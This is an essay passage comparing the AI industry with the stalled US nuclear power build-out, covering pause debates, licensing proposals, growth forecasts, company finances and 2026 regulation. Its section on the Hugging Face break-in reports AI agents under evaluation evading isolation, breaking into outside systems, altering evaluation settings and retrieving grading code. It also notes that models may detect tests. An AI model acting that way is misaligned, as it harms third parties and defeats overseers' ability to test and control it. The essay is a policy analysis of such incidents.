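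Barnett also uses nuclear power as an example, because he fears that a pause on AI could become permanent in one of three ways. Governments could write it into law because people fear AI in the way they fear human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after Fukushima, when a three-month moratorium turned into a complete phase-out. Or they could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. The German example is weaker than it looks, because an earlier government had already decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government reversed before the accident. Germany could therefore return to an old policy, which was easier than turning a short pause into a new one.

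Barnett and Heninger disagree less than this suggests. Barnett thinks existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause by gradually tightening the rules, and that only a much longer pause would need more drastic measures. Heninger concedes that most of his historical examples lasted about 50 years, and that there is far less evidence about a thousand-year pause.

Belrose's objection is harder to answer from the nuclear case, because nobody ever enforced a worldwide ban on reactors. Heninger replies that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. He also points out that the United States can enforce its laws abroad without a world government. It tried the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried although he had moved his business to the Bahamas, and had football officials arrested in Switzerland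 for corruption.

By his own account, though, preventing an invention is much easier than preventing other countries from copying it. Reactors already existed in 1978, and France, South Korea and China later built large numbers of them. So nuclear power is a poor example of preventing an invention, and its spread to other countries counts against his argument. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also rates the prospects for domestic regulation above those for international restraint, though it rates both as fairly poor.

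The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also objects that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge needed for advanced AI. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. This objection is strong against comparisons with nuclear weapons but weaker against comparisons with nuclear power, because private companies designed, sold and mostly owned American reactors by the time the orders stopped.

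The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 20 percent, but thought that if AI never arrives, there is at least a 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century. Heninger thinks this repeats the mistake of the listener in 1978. One commenter suggested that the argument confuses two probabilities. Suppose AI fails to arrive in 20 out of 100 possible futures, in 10 because war or collapse prevented it and in 10 because regulators did. Half of the futures without AI are then disastrous, although regulation caused none of the disasters. A high estimate like Alexander's could therefore be correct without being an argument against a ban.

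Other commenters were more critical of Heninger. One objected that he listed technologies that societies had stopped but left out those they had tried and failed to stop, which are mostly cheap to make and easy to make in secret. Another pointed out that a company can train and sell an AI model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so governments would find AI harder to give up than reactors. Heninger answered that policymakers don't know this and have only heard people claim it, and he noted that a British government strategy mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. His answer was reasonable in 2023, but it is less convincing now that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. A third commenter thought a 50-year halt might be almost as bad as the dangers it was meant to avoid, because most of the people he loves would die of old age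 in the meantime.

I think Korzekwa's own doubt is the most serious one for anyone who wants to stop AI, and it applies even if regulation was decisive in stalling nuclear power. The danger from reactors grows with their number, so two plants are about twice as risky as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. The stall Heninger describes left the United States with about a hundred working reactors, and a halt to AI that left a hundred dangerous systems running would be a failure.

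### Licensing AI like a reactor

The loss of nuclear power can also be an argument for strict rules early on. An article in Gizmodo argues that few countries are willing to use nuclear energy because the public learned about the bomb first, and that good regulation could prevent a similar outcome for AI. American polls don't fit this explanation very well. Thirty years after Hiroshima, Americans favoured expanding nuclear power by more than three to one, even as utilities were cancelling reactors.

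The main argument for licensing doesn't depend on why the build-out failed:

1. A serious failure of frontier AI could harm many people who never agreed to the risk.
2. When that is true, a company should have to satisfy an independent regulator before it goes ahead, because learning from disasters costs too much.
3. Reactor licensing shows that regulators and companies can work this way.
4. Governments should therefore license frontier AI.

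The argument needs evidence that licensing made reactors safer. In Alexander's summary, supporters of regulation say that regulators usually prevent bad things but prevent good things too. As an example, they say the United States had had no major nuclear accident since the NRC opened in 1975. They seem to overlook Three Mile Island, where a reactor that the NRC had licensed melted down. The meltdown shows that a licence doesn't prevent accidents, but the containment building held, which is good evidence for having several layers of protection.

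Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the nuclear comparison prominent in 2023. He told the US Senate that May that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was a precedent for regulating technology, according to Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. He also suggested a new agency to license the most capable AI models. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, also an insider in his field, had earlier called for nuclear regulation before a Senate committee, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

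But the IAEA is not a licensing body. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, explains that its safeguards give confidence that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and doubts that the model suits AI. An expert comment in WiredGov's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. Both objections are to an international agency, so they leave open whether a national regulator could license AI companies as the NRC licenses utilities. Heidy Khlaaf proposed something closer to this in her article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, published the same year.

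The comparison returned in October 2026, when David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026) reports that he also oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He thinks trial and error has become too dangerous, and cites OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests.

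Robinson wants AI laboratories to have layers of backup and slow, careful planning, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), presents this as a call for regulation, but his widely quoted remarks are about how companies should operate, which they could change without new laws. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Around the same time, the heads of the leading AI companies met at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts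 instead of government rules.

The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that voluntary care is enough. The AEC's staff had to impose safety requirements over the industry's protests, even though each utility had a monopoly in its territory and so had less reason than AI companies to cut corners to beat a rival.

Formal proposals in 2026 go further than Robinson's quoted remarks, though they borrow only parts of reactor regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. It bases these levels on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. It would also place independent examiners inside AI companies, an idea drawn from the oversight of nuclear plants and large financial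 institutions.

OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and for agreed safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop. Anthropic prefers a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's detailed framework is most specific about preemption, which would let federal law override state law, and much vaguer about how to measure a model's capabilities, where to set the thresholds, and who would do the assessing.

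A licensing system needs those parts most. The AEC licensed large reactors while many safety questions were still open, and utilities later had to pay for backfits as those questions were resolved. An AI regulator would know even less. Robinson argues that the industry hasn't managed to define alignment, the goal of making AI respect human values, let alone achieve it. He also warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once they are in use. Reactor regulators never had to solve this problem, because an emergency cooling pump works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Examiners inside the companies could at least look at how a model was built and used instead of relying on its test results alone.

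## Whether AI forecasts rest on the same assumptions

The AEC's forecasts failed largely because electricity demand stopped growing as fast as it had for decades, and because reactors cost far more than their early prices suggested. A sceptical reader could have questioned both assumptions in 1970. Readers can also question the assumptions behind today's AI forecasts, although it is too early to know how those forecasts will turn out.

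Forecasts of AI growth may be about capability (what the best models can do), installed computing power, or economic use (how much work people get from the models and what they pay for it). All three have grown quickly. The best score on a capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing power had grown 2.6 times in a year. The capacity to run agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

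Data centre construction, demand for AI and AI capability don't have to rise together. Companies could build data centres that nobody needs, or a better algorithm could raise capability without any new chips. Nuclear forecasters faced a milder version of this problem, since a gigawatt of reactor capacity produced much more electricity in 2002 than in 1980.

### Chip sales and paying customers

Chip sales are the closest thing in AI to the reactor orders that misled the AEC, because they reflect what cloud companies and AI laboratories expect to need. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A forecast of quarterly sales that extended the 2023 trend would have been almost six times too high after two years. Growth may have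 slowed further since, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Forecasts of spending are still rising. The $5.3 trillion forecast for the large cloud companies comes from Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center* (2026), published in June, and is up from $4.5 trillion before those companies reported their first-quarter results. The forecast was growing faster than data centre construction, and many planned centres had not been started.

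In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gave a broader estimate. It extends current trends to 2028, with American AI investment rising from 1.8 percent of national income in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. This is also an extrapolation, but growth slows in it, unlike in the AEC's forecasts during the order boom. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 percent of national income, so the economy can probably sustain this much spending for a while, though the comparison doesn't show whether customers will use what the money buys.

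Analysts had consistently underestimated AI spending, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), but later forecasts could still be too high. The AEC's 1962 forecast for 1980 was also too low, and the agency kept raising its forecasts until they were almost three times too high.

Financing could limit AI's growth before demand does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they will have to draw on savings or raise outside money, as utilities did in the 1970s.

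Revenue is better evidence of final demand than chip sales or spending plans. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20 percent below the company's expectations, which implies it had expected around $62 billion.

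Annualised revenue is itself a small extrapolation. A company typically takes its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day and assumes the same pace will last a year. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would bring in only $40 billion a year, so the $50 billion figure depends on the faster pace at the end of September.

Two months of flat revenue at one company, OpenAI, are weak evidence that demand has stalled. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, though that was slower than its 144 percent growth the quarter before. The two companies' combined revenue rose from about $18 billion to $27 billion, but these totals are rough because the companies count sales through partners differently. Forlini reports that the flat revenue was due at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, and that competition was increasing. OpenAI may therefore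 have lost customers to its rivals while the market kept growing, but only the other companies' fourth-quarter results can confirm that.

Like the utilities that had several reactors under way when demand stalled, AI companies have signed contracts that commit them years ahead. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed to buying about $665 billion of computing power through 2030, according to 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. The company's spending target rose by 43 percent between February and July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

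Anthropic has $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that it can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. The $441 billion that Tully says it can't cancel equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Utilities, by contrast, could cancel most of their unwanted reactors before spending much on them. Anthropic might be able to rent out computing power it didn't need, but it would find few customers if demand had fallen across the industry.

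In a Goldman Sachs downside scenario, companies struggle to make money from AI and data centre occupancy falls to around 80 percent by the end of the decade. That shortfall is small compared with the errors in nuclear-era forecasts, when even the AEC's lowest 1974 case overestimated electricity demand by a factor of 1.8. If AI companies overestimated demand by the same factor and finished everything they had planned, occupancy would be about 55 percent. They would probably stop building before then, as the utilities did.

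### A small error over ten years

Growth compounds, and so does a mistake about growth:

forecast ÷ outcome = (forecast growth factor ÷ actual growth factor)^years

Chip data that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 showed that total computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The October figure for quarterly sales was 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two figures measure slightly different things over different periods, but a forecaster could reasonably have started from either.

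| Growth per year: forecast and actual | Error after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power: 3.3 times, actually 2.5 times | 1.3 times too high | 4.0 | 16 |
| Computing power: 2.6 times, actually 2.5 times | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Electricity: 7 percent, actually 2.7 percent | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The error in the top row exceeds the AEC's worst error within ten years. The other two rows are almost the same, so the famous mistake about electricity demand grew no faster than the error from confusing 2.6 with 2.5. Nobody could reliably tell those two numbers apart from a few years of chip sales.

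Neither AI growth rate can last for ten years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia chips that draw 700 watts each. If that total grew 2.5-fold every year, it would reach about 143 billion in ten years. Without any gain in efficiency, those chips would draw 100,000 GW, about a thousand times the capacity of all American reactors. Chips will become more efficient, but growth will almost certainly have to slow long before then. A ten-year forecast therefore depends mostly on guessing when growth will slow, and past growth rates are little help with that.

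### Early prices and losses

Manufacturers sold the first turnkey reactors at a loss, and utilities then used those prices to estimate what later reactors would cost. OpenAI also operates at a loss. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By that measure, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in, while the turnkey manufacturers spent an estimated $1.86. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the full operating loss as $13.5 billion.

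The comparison fails because the manufacturers lost money on the reactors they delivered, while much of OpenAI's spending goes on models it hasn't sold yet. According to 龙, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $3.5 billion on delivering its services, mainly on running its models. It spent another $8.6 billion on research and development, including training. Customers therefore paid about $1.63 for each dollar it cost to serve them, compared with 54 cents for the buyers of turnkey reactors.

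That probably makes OpenAI's position look too good. If it stopped training new models, many customers would leave for a rival's, so some of its research spending goes toward keeping the customers it has. The company also cut its prices in July, which may have reduced the margin.

Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that AI companies can charge enough to cover nearly all their costs. According to Tully's figures, the company earned less than 70 cents per dollar spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Dina reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, or only about 3 percent of revenue.

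An end to the losses would also affect AI differently. When manufacturers stopped offering turnkey contracts, utilities had to pay the real cost of a reactor, which was too high. If investors stopped funding OpenAI's research, the company could still sell its existing models for more than they cost to run, at least for a while. Forecasts about future capability would fail first.

### The cost of a given capability

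American reactors became more expensive as the industry gained experience, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A rough comparison with reactors can use total computing power as the measure of the AI industry's experience. Computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, or about 1.7 doublings, so even a ninefold yearly fall in cost works out to a fall of about 72 percent with each doubling. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that the cost of American reactors rose 115 percent with each doubling of experience.

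The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on the test. Developers can also train a small model to do well on a known benchmark, so the cost of useful work may have fallen less than the cost of achieving a given score. Still, no plausible correction would show costs rising with experience.

Better algorithms account for much of the fall. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a company could train an equally capable model a year later with about a sixth of the computing power. A forecaster who predicts capability from chip sales alone could therefore be wrong even if the chip forecast is right. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

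One similarity between AI and the reactor industry is that companies keep building bigger systems. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for long tasks done by agents. It expects the price of the best models to rise as a result, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models that soon match today's best. Electricity buyers had no such option, because a new reactor in 1985 produced the same electricity as one from 1970 at a much higher cost.

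### What AI competes with

A kilowatt-hour from a reactor is identical to one from a coal plant, so nuclear power had to compete mainly on price. In an online argument about AI timelines, one commenter compared nuclear power to jetpacks, flying cars and Moon bases, which he said had all disappointed forecasters because they offered no economic gain over what people already had. Another commenter replied that regulation caused most of nuclear power's cost, and cited Devanney's figures as evidence that reasonably safe reactors could be far cheaper. The first commenter pointed to paid-off reactors from the 1970s. Their electricity costs $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with $28 from a paid-off gas plant.

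This is a good argument against expecting too much from cheaper construction, since even a reactor that cost nothing to build would save nothing compared with an existing gas plant. But the $29 for nuclear includes staff and inspections that lighter rules might reduce, and the $28 for gas leaves out the harm from burning it. The comparison therefore shows that removing regulation was unlikely to make electricity ten times cheaper, but regulation could still have done damage.

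The same commenter expected AI to pass this test, because chips and electricity cost far less than supporting a person. But suppose a task takes a worker who costs $60 an hour one hour to do. A model can do it for $1, but the worker needs half an hour to check the result, so the total is $31. Making the model free would save only one more dollar, while making it reliable enough to check in six minutes would bring the total down to $7. So where AI competes with people, the gain can depend much more on capability than on price, and falling prices alone are weak evidence that its use will spread.

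AI companies also compete with one another, and in that market their product is much more like electricity, since several models can write an acceptable summary or routine code. In late July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent and of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, attributes the cuts to pressure from rivals, to open models such as Kimi K3 that were catching up, and to business customers who had become more careful about spending. Forlini reports that by December Google's latest model was taking market share and Amazon had released its own open model.

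A customer who leaves OpenAI for Google still uses AI, whereas a utility that chose coal did not buy a reactor. Competition between AI companies therefore threatens forecasts of a company's revenue, and the contracts that depend on that revenue, more than forecasts of total AI use. If customers tripled their use of Luna after its price cut, OpenAI's revenue from the model would still fall by 40 percent.

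## Whether rules, accidents or opposition could stall AI in the same way

People who warn that regulators could kill AI as they killed nuclear power rarely describe how it would happen. One critic of the comparison, who works in energy, tried to spell it out in an online discussion. Another participant had told him that overregulation really did play a huge part in making reactors uncompetitive, even if people simplify the story. He didn't feel able to dispute that, so he translated the nuclear case into AI terms literally:

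1. Governments keep changing the rules for AI.
2. The changes stop large training runs partway through.
3. AI becomes too expensive to compete with human workers and never takes off.
4. Governments later remove the rules, but the industry doesn't recover, because its engineers have left and nobody remembers how to build a large language model at a reasonable cost.

He wasn't sure anyone who uses the comparison means this, and he thought vaccine development was a better example of rules holding back progress. But versions of all four steps happened to American reactors, so it is worth checking what each would require.

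Backfits did so much damage because reactors took so long to build, whereas a company can train and sell an AI model within a year. The NRC and its predecessor took four years to turn one proposal about radiation doses into a rule. At that speed, developers would release and replace several generations of models before an agency finished. An emergency order would be faster, but even then a developer could save a partly trained model and use the chips for other work, while a half-built reactor is worth little.

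To price AI out of the market, rules would have to raise its cost faster than technology lowers it. The overnight cost of American reactors rose 7 to 14 times, from all causes together. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls ninefold a year. The time needed to absorb a one-off increase is:

years = log(cost increase) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

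A tenfold increase in the cost of AI would set it back by a little over a year. If benchmarks overstate what the models can do and costs are really falling only threefold a year, the delay would be about two years. Rules that slowed research as well as raising costs would cause a longer delay.

A rule that requires human labour would be harder to overcome through technical progress. If the law required a $60-an-hour worker to spend half an hour checking each result, each task would cost at least $30, however cheap the model became. Such rules are plausible in medicine or law, and they resemble the practice on nuclear sites, where much of the money went on people checking and recording other people's work. But they would limit particular uses of AI, not the development of more capable models.

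Of the steps that stalled nuclear power, the loss of skills is the least likely to recur in AI. The reactor industry lost its experienced builders over decades without new projects. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and anyone can download the weights of open models, so developers would probably still know how to build what they already have. People who favour a long pause expect progress in algorithms to slow sharply as money and talent move elsewhere, which could set the industry back by years.

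### Waiting and moving

| | American reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 9.3 years on average | less than a year |
| Time to recover the cost | up to 30 years | perhaps a few years |
| Can the owner move production abroad? | no | yes, with enough chips and electricity |
| Companies to regulate | four manufacturers, dozens of utilities | about five leading developers |
| When approval comes | before construction and again before operation | before release or internal use, in current proposals |

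A reactor's owner pays interest during a delay, but the finished plant can still sell the same electricity for decades. An AI model loses its value much faster. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival can train an equally capable model with about 64 percent of the computing power after three months, and with 17 percent after a year. A year's wait for a licence could therefore cost a developer most of its model's value.

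Utilities had no competitors in their territories, so they could postpone reactors without losing customers, and many did. An AI developer that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if every developer has to wait, none falls behind.

AI investors also depend less on what future regulators do. Someone who paid for a reactor in 1975 needed the rules to stay tolerable into the next century, but an AI developer that expects to break even in a few years can ignore most later rule changes. Long infrastructure contracts like Anthropic's weaken this advantage.

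An AI developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, whereas a Georgia utility couldn't escape American rules by building its reactor in France. A rule about training might therefore just move the work abroad. A rule about sales is harder to avoid, because a company that trains abroad still wants American customers. The small number of companies also makes evasion harder. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and she thinks that is few enough for the government to assess them itself. But her count leaves out most of the Chinese developers, and American rules would have little effect on a company that sold nothing in the United States.

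### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like nuclear reactors because they are large, cost a great deal before they earn anything, and have people living nearby. Gallup found that Americans are more opposed to having a data centre nearby than a nuclear plant. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the opposition comes from both parties.

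Local opponents have already halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment, according to an estimate cited in the magazine Resources. That is about 3 percent of the $5.3 trillion that Goldman Sachs forecasts the largest cloud companies will spend. The two figures cover different companies and places, and delayed projects may still go ahead, so the comparison shows only that opponents haven't stopped most of the construction. More than a dozen states have considered moratoria on new data centres, and a federal moratorium has also been proposed.

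Local opponents kept reactors out of Bodega Bay and a few other places, but utilities could usually build somewhere else. Opponents of the Shoreham plant had much more power because it was already built and couldn't be moved. A company that loses a data centre site can look for another county, or another country if it has to. A national moratorium, or state moratoria covering the places with spare electricity, would be much harder to avoid.

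President Trump is unlikely to support one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he wants data centres built quickly despite local concerns, and promises that technology companies will be good for the areas where they build. Money may help persuade the neighbours. Resources describes a large solar project in Indiana that faced strong opposition at first and now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and land leases. Such payments may persuade people who worry about their electricity bills, but probably not those who oppose a data centre because they fear AI itself.

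Even a complete halt to data centre construction wouldn't stop AI from improving the way a halt to reactor construction stopped nuclear capacity from growing. Existing data centres would keep running, as existing reactors did, but they could also run better models each year. Progress would still slow as computing power became scarcer. Blocking construction would carry over to AI more directly than the other ways opposition slowed reactors.

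### The rules in December 2026

AI is unpopular in a way that nuclear power wasn't when utilities stopped ordering reactors. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. It found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. But utilities cancelled reactors while most of the public still supported them, so public opinion is a poor guide to what gets built. People who want AI to develop more slowly also may not want to stop it.

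Politicians have responded but have not yet passed a federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Of the three proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to reactor licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest and has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even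 internally, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

The SAFE AI Act would let the government require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds, a power no reactor regulator needed. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. If Congress passed the act, the government could stall AI on purpose, without rules gradually tightening or costs rising. But apart from emergency orders to halt, most of the measures would take 18 months to start. By then, at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match today's best models with about a fifteenth of the computing power.

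An ordinary licence requirement could stall AI through delay if developers had to wait for a slow regulator. A utility without an operating licence couldn't run its reactor, however long the review took. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, according to Khan, would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release. An understaffed agency could hold up every new model under a system like the NRC's, while under OpenAI's plan it would do the industry no harm but be of little use to the public.

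Opponents of nuclear reactors did much of their work in public hearings. A licensing law could give opponents of AI a similar opportunity if it let outsiders contest each approval. They would not have to persist as long as the opponents of reactors did, because a delay of a few months could seriously harm a new model's prospects.

The choice of the Commerce Department creates a conflict of interest that the AEC also had, between promoting an industry and supervising it. The department traditionally promotes industry's interests, according to a Lawfare article about a possible supervisor for frontier AI. The AEC's conflict made its safety judgements hard to trust even when they were sound. The article still favours a supervisor inside the department, on the grounds that truly independent agencies no longer exist, so any agency's attitude will follow the party in power.

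Some state rules are already binding, including California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which carries penalties. At the federal level, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

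In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have control standards and review committees by the end of January 2027. But auditors can't do much until someone fully defines the "key areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor, and IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has done so.

### Developers who ask for limits

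Unlike most reactor sellers, some of the people building AI are asking for restraint. Rugaber and colleagues describe Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". Lehane (2026) quotes him in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and commits OpenAI to seeking international agreement on when development should slow or stop, even if that means models improve more slowly.

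Reactor makers did nothing comparable during the boom. The industry objected to many of the AEC's safety requirements, and utilities that postponed reactors in the 1970s did so because they lacked money and customers. The utilities created their own safety body in 1979, after an accident had shown them how much damage one badly run plant could do.

The AI companies' appeals are partly self-interested. A developer loses much less if everyone slows down than if it slows down alone, so it has reason to ask for a common rule. Strict requirements could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. Khan notes that audits and compulsory evaluations could be a costly barrier for a startup about to reach the frontier. These motives don't make the warnings insincere, but legislators should examine the companies' proposals in detail.

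The detailed proposals are more modest than the speeches. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in October to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. In Washington in late 2026, the industry says it wants restrictions and is negotiating over how strict they should be, whereas Pethokoukis's warning assumes that activists impose them on an unwilling industry.

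### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

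There were other failures. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, after being told the tests were simulations. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* mentions an Australian government healthcare website that an OpenAI agent breached in June. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune.

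OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and the political response was quick. On 16 September a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The White House accord followed within two weeks. In October the government's new AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

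After Three Mile Island, by comparison, the NRC issued its emergency planning rule only in August 1980, but it could order every reactor owner to comply, and did. No federal agency yet has that power over AI developers, so the break-in has mostly produced promises and draft bills.

It has also done much less financial damage. Three Mile Island's owner lost a nearly new reactor, while OpenAI lost no comparable asset. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, but reporters blamed a disappointing model and stronger competition. In August, Goldman Sachs was still forecasting rapid growth in AI investment.

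So the break-in has affected politicians, but not investors, the way Three Mile Island did. To have the same effect on investors, an AI accident would have to cost its owner a large part of the business or make lenders doubt every developer. An accident would also be more likely to stall AI if demand were already weak. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1979, so Three Mile Island hit an industry with little reason to keep expanding, whereas AI companies are still competing for computing power.

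The incident also exposed a weakness in licensing models at release. A reactor can't melt down before it is fuelled and started up, so an operating licence comes before that risk begins. These agents did their damage during an evaluation, so a licence to sell the model would have come too late. Even the SAFE AI Act's test before internal use could itself be dangerous unless the test environment is secure.

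### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at Three Mile Island led utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026) traces its creation to the need for "qualified and competent people" to run the plants. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and tell its managers what is wrong. It has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

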